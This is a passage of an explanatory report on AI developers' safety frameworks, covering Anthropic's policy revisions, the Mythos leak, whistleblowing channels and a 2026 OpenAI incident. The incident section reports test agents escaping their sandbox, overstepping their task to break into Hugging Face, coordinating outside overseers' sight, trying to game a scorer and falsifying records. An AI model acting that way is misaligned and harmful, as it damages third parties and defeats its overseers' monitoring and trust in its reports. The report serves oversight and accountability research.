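| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under the same thresholds as chemical and biological weapons | Removed |
| Higher weapons threshold | Substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme | Significant help with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 |

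Anthropic cut back its promises about future models, but Williams and Freund stress that it did not weaken any safeguard it already had. In return, Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals against which it grades its own progress. One goal is to have an internal red team that finds more jailbreaks than the hundreds of people in its bounty programme. Anthropic calls these goals non-binding, but says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it failed to meet it.

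Anthropic revised the higher weapons threshold again on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3. It explained the change in one sentence in its changelog, writing that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". The required level of harm seems to have dropped from damage far beyond COVID-19 in version 3.0 to an event at least as bad as COVID-19 in the policy in force by July. That policy also describes the ability more concretely, as replacing a rare specialist on a well-funded team.

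Anthropic made some smaller changes earlier. In October 2024, it turned its threshold for models that can survive and spread by themselves into a checkpoint that only prompts further testing, because it had decided that this ability, at the level first considered, did not need ASL-3 protections. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time it built a model at the current one. Two months later, just before first applying the ASL-3 security standard, it stopped requiring the standard to prevent model theft by any sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that amateur weapon-makers were more likely to get help through a widely shared jailbreak than through a stolen model.

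### Clauses about rivals

Even before the rewrite, Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version of the policy broadened this exception to cover a rival that was on track to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could in that case lower its own requirements, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and invest heavily in persuading the US government to act.

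In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause, which lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the rival has done this. It must also conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

The clause does not change the capability threshold. A model would still be classified as Critical, but OpenAI could release it with weaker protections. The argument is that strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm if criminals can use an equally capable one elsewhere. This is reasonable for a danger that one unguarded model makes available to everyone, but less so for a danger that grows with each additional model, such as an AI system attacking something on its own. The requirement that OpenAI's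 safeguards stay stronger than the rival's also becomes weak if the rival has almost none.

OpenAI added safeguards for Astra rather than lowering them. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company announced a rewrite of the whole framework in August because most of the text dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. The new version had apparently not appeared by early December.

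### The case for changing the rules

Anthropic presents the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would also fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic therefore turned its stricter promises into recommendations for all developers.

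Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he reports that the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of having models within two years that would probably cross the old policy's highest thresholds. Anthropic would then have needed to protect its models against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much.

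Karnofsky says this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it. A Risk Report's writers have less reason to avoid concluding that a model is dangerous if that conclusion does not automatically stop the company's work.

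Anthropic also found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Karnofsky once hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act. He now thinks pausing on such uncertain evidence would probably look like a false alarm.

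He still credits the old policy with getting many departments at Anthropic to cooperate on blocking jailbreaks, which he doubts would have happened otherwise. He thinks that goal worked because it was ambitious but achievable, whereas an impossible goal encourages staff to satisfy the wording of a rule without serving its purpose. He thinks it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but he objects to treating every change as suspect.

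### The case against

The main complaint is that people had relied on the old promises. Mowshowitz, in the first of the two posts, argues that the apparent commitment to pause helped Anthropic recruit people who worried about AI and answer critics who thought it should not build frontier models. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees told him the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks the company should be held accountable for breaking a promise.

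Anthropic argues that it always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that the policy openly stated the exception for reckless rivals. Karnofsky nevertheless accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that the commitment was binding. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, writes that the company and many of its staff made the early commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement". The exception was also narrower than the new rule, because it allowed Anthropic to respond to a dangerous rival, whereas version 3.0 can let Anthropic cross a threshold first.

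Critics also worry that a company will fit its standards to the products it wants to sell. Version 3.0 relies heavily on "strong arguments" for safety, and Anthropic normally decides whether its own arguments are strong. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit serious sabotage, but doubts that Anthropic would stop accepting such arguments when he would. Chris Painter of METR also worried that, without clear thresholds, danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

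Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They think an honest statement of Anthropic's limits is better than a promise it would break, or an exception that would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. But they fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also think the collective action argument gives Anthropic a reason to campaign harder for regulation than it has.

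Karnofsky's point about incentives supports both sides. If reaching a threshold was so burdensome that staff felt pressure to avoid it, that is a good reason to redesign the policy, but also a reason to trust the company's earlier findings somewhat less, including its finding that Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4.

### Telling a correction from an evasion

A developer that corrects a bad threshold should be able to identify a fault that would exist even if none of its models were close to the threshold. It should also judge its current model by the old wording before switching, and the new wording should cover the same danger. Evasion is more likely if the change mainly spares the company an obligation for a model it already has or will soon have. Timing alone is weak evidence of evasion, because developers often discover a threshold's faults only when they try to apply it.

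The removal of AI R&D-4 is a mixed case. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 by the old threshold first, and the ambiguity it complained about was real. But the collective action argument hardly applies, because Anthropic already had ASL-3 security and was writing sabotage reports that covered much of what an affirmative case would need. It could have kept the threshold and assumed that Opus 4.6 had crossed it, as it had done with Opus 4 and the biological weapons threshold. The new sabotage threshold covers much of the same danger, but Anthropic still gave up its promise to show that the risk was acceptable just when it might have had to keep it.

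The 3.1 clarification looks like a correction, since it confirmed an older meaning and fixed a fault in the baseline. The July addition is harder to defend as a correction, because Anthropic has no lower research threshold that would cover a model that prevents a large slowdown.

Dropping the pause and the security requirement was a withdrawal from a standard that Anthropic still thinks safety requires, not a correction. Anthropic still recommends roughly the same level of security for the whole industry, but it no longer promises to meet that level alone. That may be the right choice in a race. In its favour, Anthropic announced the change openly and before any model had reached the thresholds concerned. According to Thomas, staff were discussing something like it as early as January 2025, so it was not a sudden response to one model.

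Cyber operations are the least satisfactory case. In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to keep assessing them and said it might use tiered access or phased releases for models with advanced cyber abilities. It removed the category in version 3.0 without explaining why in the policy. Staff began using Mythos Preview the day that version took effect, and six weeks later Anthropic restricted access to the model because of its hacking ability. Deliberate evasion is unlikely. The old text had required only testing and some thought about safeguards, so removing it did not make a release much easier, and Anthropic then acted more cautiously than either version required. But the restriction showed that the danger was serious, and Anthropic still did not restore the category in the versions it published in April, May and July.

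Anthropic also gave no reason in the policy for removing nuclear and radiological weapons. Williams and Freund suggest Anthropic may have come to think these risks, like cyber operations, were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz proposes adding a section to each Risk Report that lists the risks Anthropic has left out and explains why. The May revision of the higher weapons threshold looks more like a correction, because the new version appears to cover less extreme disasters than version 3.0 did, but Anthropic gave only one sentence of explanation for such an important change.

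OpenAI has so far followed a better order, since it applied its old cyber threshold to Astra before replacing the framework. The more important question is whether Astra would still count as Critical under the new version. OpenAI could answer it by publishing Astra's ratings under both versions and explaining any difference.

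## What have leaks and insiders revealed?

A mistake on Anthropic's website first revealed Claude Mythos Preview to the public, twelve days before the company announced the model. Readers can therefore compare what leaked with what Anthropic then chose to publish.

### The Mythos leak

Anthropic manages its website with another company's software, which makes uploaded files public unless someone changes a setting. In March 2026 the public files included close to 3,000 items that Anthropic had never published on its news or research pages. Many were discarded images and logos, according to Fortune's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), but they also included plans for a private retreat for European chief executives and a draft blog post announcing a model called Claude Mythos. *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, a blogger's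 reconstruction on iter.ca, reports that Anthropic created and last edited the draft on 13 March, so it may have been readable for almost two weeks.

Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, found the material separately. Fortune told Anthropic about it on Thursday 26 March and published the story that evening. Anthropic closed the store to public searches and blamed "human error". It also confirmed that it was testing a new model, which it called "a step change" and its most capable so far. The blogger at iter.ca found that old versions of the deleted draft were still readable after this fix and emailed Anthropic late that night. The company had blocked access to them by the next morning.

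Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February. The public did not know about it for the first 30 days, and had no official account of it until Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, after 42 days. Some customers knew sooner. Anthropic told Fortune that "early access customers" were already trying the model.

The leak may also have changed the announcement date. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic brought it forward, but gives no source. The draft already had headings and a publication date, so an announcement was probably due soon.

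### The draft and the system card

The table compares the parts of the draft that Nolan quotes or describes with what Anthropic published on 7 April. Digital Watch collected the scores and prices.

| Subject | Leaked draft | Published in April |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | A new tier named Capybara, larger, more intelligent and more expensive than Opus | Anthropic's most capable model, named Claude Mythos Preview, at $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output |
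| Coding and reasoning | "Dramatically higher scores" than Opus 4.6 | 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, which is 16.6 points above Opus 4.6; 97.6% on a mathematics olympiad, against 42.3% |
| Cyber risk | "Far ahead of any other AI model" and a sign of more such models to come | Able to find and exploit zero-days without help; a "striking leap" over Anthropic's earlier models |
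| Release plan | Early access for a small group, to give defenders a head start; not yet ready for general release | No general release; access for selected organisations, for defensive work only |

The draft was right that the jump in ability was large, that hacking was the main worry, and that defenders would get the model first. Its warning about a coming "wave" of similar models also held up, since OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity five months later. The claim that the model was ahead of "any other AI model" is harder to check because it covers rivals' unreleased models. The system card's narrower comparison with Anthropic's own earlier models is easier to support.

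The release plan in the draft differs in emphasis from what Anthropic said in April. The draft described early access as the beginning of a cautious rollout, while in April Anthropic presented restricted access as a decision against general release. Anthropic may have become more worried in between, or the draft may have been an early version.

The leaked passages contained much less about how Anthropic was using the model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the system card, describes wide use in research, model training and security, sometimes without frequent human involvement. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as very low but higher than for earlier models, and admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. The system card adds that Anthropic found oversights late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate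 the model, and that the model's gains were above the previous trend. Anthropic attributed those gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research. Nolan's account of the draft includes none of this, although these details matter more for judging the company's safeguards than the name of a product tier does.

The leak also could not show that the claims were true. The passages Nolan quotes contain no scores or test conditions, and phrases like "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed" are normal in a product launch, so a sceptic could reasonably have discounted the claims in March. Anthropic's confirmation established that the model existed and that the company thought highly of it, but outsiders had to wait for the system card to see the evidence.

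### An unannounced model or a broken promise?

Anthropic's policy did not require the company to announce every model it used internally. But version 3.0 of the policy, in force when the leak happened, contained two requirements that might have applied to Mythos Preview.

The first was an earlier form of the 30-day rule for internal models. It gave Anthropic 30 days to publish a discussion of risk after determining that an internal model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. If Anthropic made that determination on 24 February, when staff began using the model, the discussion was due on 26 March, which happened to be the day of the leak. Anthropic published it on 7 April, which would have been twelve days late. If Anthropic made the determination on 8 March or later, it met the deadline.

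Anthropic does not appear to have published the date of any such determination. It later described heavy internal use, which suggests that the rule may have applied early on, but heavy use is not necessarily the "fully autonomous research" that automatically brings a model under the rule. Anthropic's first Risk Report doesn't resolve this, because it covered no model more capable than Opus 4.6 and seems to have come out the day internal use of Mythos Preview began.

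*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* concerns the second duty, to publish such a discussion on public deployment. The post argues that Anthropic treated the restricted April release as a public deployment, and that if that release was public, so was the earlier access for customers, and the discussion was due then. Anthropic's statement to Fortune shows that this access had begun by 26 March. One commenter replied that Anthropic may have prepared the paperwork for a planned general release before changing its mind, in which case the paperwork does not show how it classified the restricted release. This second charge seems the weaker one, because a trial with a few customers is not a public release in the ordinary sense.

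The leak therefore revealed an unannounced model and raised a fair question about a deadline, but it did not establish a breach. Even meeting the deadline would not have guaranteed that the public heard about the hacking, because a footnote in version 3.0 limited the relevant risks to those arising from the policy's thresholds, which left out cyberattacks.

Of the four gaps, the leak most clearly revealed a disclosure gap, because Anthropic rated its best model's capabilities well above anything it had told the public. The gap may have been smaller for the authorities. Digital Watch reports, without giving a date, that Anthropic briefed US officials, including the government's cybersecurity agency, before the external release.

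Anyone who read the leaked draft alongside the policy could also see a level gap, the missing cyber threshold. Evidence about the coverage gap came only in April, when Anthropic described its internal use. The leak did not show a measurement gap, although Anthropic wrote in the draft that it wanted to understand the risks "even beyond what we learn in our own testing".

### How a concern travels inside a company

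Employees could have known all this weeks before Fortune did. An employee who thinks the company is breaking its safety policy, or misleading people about a model, can tell a manager, use a formal reporting channel, or go to a regulator or journalist. A formal channel is useful only if the report reaches someone who can investigate it and is not its subject.

Anthropic staff can report a suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or under their own names. Under the current version, Anthropic promises them a choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company investigates, documents its findings and corrects the problem if the report is substantiated. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports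 and prompt notice of any substantiated report involving a material safety risk. Anthropic "may" also tell the public in such a case, but it doesn't have to.

The detailed rules are in a separate noncompliance policy. Anthropic released a new version to staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March, two days before the Mythos leak. The new version added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. AIWI, a whistleblowing group, analysed what appears to be the previous version and stressed that it was not a complete whistleblowing policy, because it covered only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Illegal conduct and other wrongdoing fell under policies that Anthropic had not published.

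That limit matters for gaps in governed capability. Suppose an engineer at the company that built Heron knows about the retest and sees that the public page still shows the first result. If the framework has no rule about updating the page, the company has not breached it, so the engineer needs a channel that accepts reports of misleading statements as well as breaches. Similarly, an Anthropic employee who was alarmed by Mythos Preview's hacking in March would have had trouble naming any part of the policy that the company was violating.

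Employees also need to know enough to notice a problem. Anthropic promises to share its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and to give all regular-clearance staff minimally redacted versions. People who have read both an internal version and the public one can tell whether the public one leaves out something important. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

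### What companies told the Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute asked companies about whistleblowing for its Summer 2026 index. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta answered in detail, and all three claimed that their investigators can open a case on their own, even one involving senior management, and hire outside experts without approval. Google DeepMind replied that nothing had changed since the previous year, and Z.ai skipped the questions.

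The institute asked whether each company's policy explicitly covers misleading communications about AI capabilities, or discrepancies between public claims and internal practices. Anthropic and Meta said theirs did. OpenAI selected the other four kinds of concern on the list, including violations of its safety framework and pressure to suppress safety concerns, but not this one. An OpenAI employee might still be able to report a misleading claim as a safety concern or a violation of law.

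The institute also scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 features of a good whistleblowing system. The table shows the four highest-scoring companies' overall averages and their scores on five of the features.

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Anonymous two-way contact with investigators | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
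| Separate channel for reports about senior executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Protection for going to the media as a last resort | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Protection for reporting deception or concealment about AI risk | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Regular measurement of how well the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The institute gave a zero wherever it found no information, so some companies may do better in practice than their scores here. Anthropic, for instance, has promised that a board member will receive complaints about one officer only, which partly meets the need for a channel above the executives. The last row is more troubling because all nine companies in the index scored zero on it, so outsiders have little way of knowing whether anyone uses these channels or whether a report ever changed a decision.

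Asked about outside disclosure, OpenAI chose the option that its policy broadly protects people who go to external parties, which the question defined to include journalists and civil-society groups. But its accompanying note mentioned only government agencies that enforce laws. An employee who took a story like Mythos to Fortune could therefore be in a much weaker position than one who took it to a regulator. Some state laws now also protect employees who go to regulators.

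Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the institute criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Her dispute with Meta was over a memoir, not an AI model. The index also records resignations over safety at OpenAI and a 2024 campaign there for a "right to warn" the public. At xAI, insiders leaked documents about a project that asked more than 200 employees to film their faces for training. The index doesn't describe any of these cases as revealing a model more capable than its developer had admitted.

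A lack of leaks could mean that there was little to reveal, that internal channels worked, or that employees were afraid to speak. The index treats it as a sign of a healthy company where staff resolve problems internally. That is plausible when there is other evidence that the company is open, but a company whose employees were afraid to speak would also have few leaks.

### How much leaks can contribute

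Leaks are valuable because they can inform the public before a company plans to. Fortune's story gave the public twelve days' notice of Mythos Preview and prompted a confirmation from Anthropic within hours. Without that confirmation, the leaked draft would have been much weaker evidence. The blogger at iter.ca began investigating partly to find out whether it was real.

The Mythos leak depended on a website setting that Anthropic has since changed, and a similar mistake may never happen at a company with more to hide. Chance also determined what leaked. The exposed store was for publicity material, so the public got a sales announcement and not the internal test results or the list of process errors. The leak revealed a good deal about Anthropic's plans for customers but almost nothing about how well it was supervising the model.

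Leaks can also help attackers. On 31 March, Anthropic accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). The code held further signs of the Capybara model, but these added little to what the public already knew. Paz, who reviewed the code, thought sophisticated attackers might learn enough about Anthropic's systems to help them get around safeguards. Anthropic said the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

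The Mythos draft probably did little harm of this kind. A leak from the team testing the model could have been far worse because, according to Digital Watch, more than 99% of the software flaws the model had found were still unpatched on 7 April. The public had a strong interest in knowing that such a model existed, but publishing the unpatched flaws would have put users of that software at risk.

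A company can disclose roughly how capable an internal model is without announcing a product. In August, Anthropic described two internal models in its Risk Report, calling them only Model 1 and Model 2, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report*. One was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and the other was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Anthropic could probably have published a similar notice about Mythos Preview in early March, without a product name or any detail useful to an attacker.

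## How did a breach at Hugging Face expose an unreleased OpenAI model?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when two of them left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data. The two were GPT-5.6 Sol, a new product, and an unreleased research prototype, which did most of the damage. The public apparently learned of the prototype only because OpenAI had to explain the attack.

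### From the first warnings to the disclosure

OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. It ran many copies of each model as agents and meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Agents had begun getting around both restrictions in May, during the training of several research models. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

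| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days from the start of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet | 46 before |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop | 14 before |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service | 6 before |
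| 7 July | Cyber tests resume, using a rebuilt version of the service | 4 before |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access | 2 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 5 after |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about its own systems | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 after |
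| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports | 46 after |

People at OpenAI had noticed much of this behaviour before the breach, but not everyone who needed to know about it did. The leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that agents had been sending each other messages, or why that mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI largely agrees, conceding in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

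When Hugging Face disclosed the breach, it knew that a system of AI agents was responsible but not which model the agents used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). No one publicly identified the attacker for five days. On the second of those days, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

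OpenAI issued its statement ten days after the breach began. It had received the alert that led to its discovery only two days earlier, and it responded quickly, taking about a day to make the connection and another to announce it.

By 19 July, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and a security tool flagged that activity, not the Hugging Face breach. Responders then found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the logins because of its breach, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out. Hugging Face could still have made the connection, because its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

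### The model behind the attack

OpenAI (2026) first described the second model only as "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggested that it planned to release the model. A week later, OpenAI said the model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release, and that the company had since deactivated and encrypted it.

The prototype was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, so its greater ability probably came from its training rather than its size. Only a few staff used it, for research.

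The number of users is a poor guide to how heavily OpenAI was using the model. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents across several models, and that some agents ran for days. They estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the prototype and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

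This matters because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment when the company uses a High cyber model internally on a large scale. It is unclear whether a few researchers running thousands of agents in a test would count as large-scale use. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that critics had already accused OpenAI in February of skipping these safeguards for its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model could also operate independently for long periods. Tyler Johnson, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, argues that the models in the July attack clearly could. OpenAI's reading of the framework is also debatable, because the framework mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the risk but not when it lists the required safeguards.

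OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on the tests that led to the breach. The company had also left out from those tests the filters and standing instructions that restrain its products. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because by August the company knew what to look for.

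The filters were left out on purpose, as is normal in cyber tests, to prevent a measurement gap. Leaving them out also made the agents more dangerous to everyone outside the test. That is a good reason to monitor such tests more closely than ordinary use, but OpenAI was monitoring them less closely.

Astra did not take part in the attack on Hugging Face, but another unreleased model from the same family was active on 19 July. OpenAI reports that the model's agents regained administrator access to an internal service, then gained control of a cluster of research computers. OpenAI stresses that this was a distinct model with different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

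OpenAI's announcement on 7 August that Astra "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face" was therefore accurate, but readers could have wrongly concluded that no closely related model had done anything similar. The models' different post-training is a good reason not to assume that Astra would behave the same way. It gives less reason to think Astra couldn't, since models in one family presumably share much of their underlying ability.

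### Was the prototype already at the Critical level?

OpenAI does not appear to have published a rating for the prototype under its Preparedness Framework. On 28 July, it promised to take the matter to its Safety Advisory Group and its Safety and Security Committee after finishing its review. The technical report published four weeks later described what those bodies do but gave no rating.

OpenAI's later statements do not settle the question. On 1 September, the company called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level", which would be true even if it had never rated the prototype. Two days later, it called Astra its first model "to reach" Critical, which implies that the prototype had not. Fortune (2026) described Astra as the first such model that OpenAI "plans to release", which does not rule out an unreleased model at the same level.

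Either of the framework's two conditions is enough for a Critical rating. The agents' conduct only partly meets the first, which requires zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened systems. The agents found and used several unknown flaws, but mainly in software at two companies. Johnson told Nolan that a plain reading puts the models over the threshold, though he conceded that the flaws might not cover every level of severity.

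The second condition, a novel end-to-end attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal, fits much better. The agents were told to exploit one specified flaw in a test program, but they chose to attack Hugging Face, and planned and carried out the attack themselves. Within 13 hours of first running their own commands on a single Hugging Face machine, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. OpenAI concluded that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", and described the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

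About 700 agents took part, and Wijk and colleagues found that they achieved some things together that they could not have achieved alone. The threshold describes what "a model" can do, but it would be odd to exclude this teamwork when OpenAI let Astra direct subordinate agents in the tests behind its Critical rating. A criminal with enough money could also run hundreds of copies of a model. The agents benefited from login details that other people had left exposed, as human attackers do.

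The breach was therefore strong evidence that the prototype met the second condition, though it is unclear how OpenAI interprets "novel" and "hardened". At the very least, OpenAI would have had trouble ruling out the Critical level, the standard it applied to Astra on 7 August. That was 17 days after OpenAI took responsibility for the breach, and the formal rating of Astra followed 25 days later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain "how this threshold works". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating.

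A Critical rating would have triggered the framework's halt on development. But by 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it, so the missing rating probably made little difference to how the company handled that model. It mattered more to the public, because a published decision, whether Critical or not, would have shown how OpenAI applied the framework's vague terms to a model it had no plans to sell, before it had to apply them to Astra.

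### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had shared. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

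Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and that about 700 of those joined the attack. They also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because the agents believed that a scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. The usual explanation, which OpenAI gave in July, is that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions, but the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of setting up the board. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

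Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. Investigators Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly limited agents to one intended flaw, and that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. This is evidence that the models had not simply misunderstood an order to hack.

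Some of the evidence was unreliable because agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records, although the examples the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

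OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. That period excluded the training runs in May and the events of 19 July, including those involving Astra's relative. The investigators also had no mandate to ask whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. They could not run the prototype to see what else it would do.

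OpenAI gave reasons for these limits. It chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the internal service that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. It had cut off access to the prototype, even for its own researchers. The limits are sensible for a study of one attack, but much less suitable for finding out what OpenAI's unreleased models can do, because they exclude the early signs of the ability and the model most closely related to the next product.

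OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from the general scope and terms of their work. It used this power to protect its intellectual property, and its cuts included some context about how it had trained and used the prototype. The investigators say that, apart from the cuts they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions. They stand by their findings and praise OpenAI for inviting them back twice with more data.

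Common Dreams quotes two critics, Arnold and Llerena, who object that the only people to examine the incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body, modelled on the agency that investigates US plane crashes, that can compel documents and testimony. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of policy and safety groups also asked the government for an independent investigation.

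The critics are right to object to the terms, because a company that chooses the dates, questions and redactions can keep investigators away from its worst problems, even unintentionally. But as Platformer points out, OpenAI had no obligation to publish this much detail, so without its consent there would probably have been no outside account.

### What an incident can prove

Unlike many practice networks, Hugging Face's network had a security team defending it, and the agents still made substantial progress before the team stopped them. The breach shows that OpenAI's models had this level of ability in July.

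The attack shows only the minimum the agents could do. They were trying to fool a scoring system, not to do as much damage as possible, and they might have achieved more with a different aim. The breach is also weak evidence about the danger from ordinary customers. OpenAI found that giving models the tools and instructions they have in ChatGPT could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. But that result measures how the models tend to behave, and they would still be able to attack if someone got around the restraints.

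This evidence came from a breach that harmed Hugging Face. The agents obtained login details for its internal systems and copied four private collections of its code. The company had to contain the breach and investigate it before it knew who was responsible. For biological weapons, evidence that came from actual harm would come far too late.

The public also learns from incidents only if somebody notices and reports them. On 26 May, before the July breach, agents in a separate OpenAI research run used Hugging Face users' accounts without permission. OpenAI described this episode in its technical report three months later, and has found no connection with the July breach. Its review also found that models had entered a few accounts on other services during other tests.

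*Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary on the incident, argues that outsiders know about the failures inside OpenAI only because of the attack on Hugging Face. This is plausible, because OpenAI apparently told the public nothing until an outside company was involved. It had found on 5 July that agents had taken control of one of its services, and it told the maker of the exploited software about the flaw the next day. Some dangerous abilities may never have a victim who could report them. For example, if a prototype had become able to do most of OpenAI's AI research, no other company would have found evidence of that in its own security logs.

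## What can outsiders infer from published results and documents?

Outsiders can also learn about unreleased models without a breach or a leak. Developers announce what these models have achieved and sometimes release measurements of them. They publish frameworks and system cards, which readers can check against each other.

### Achievements of unreleased models

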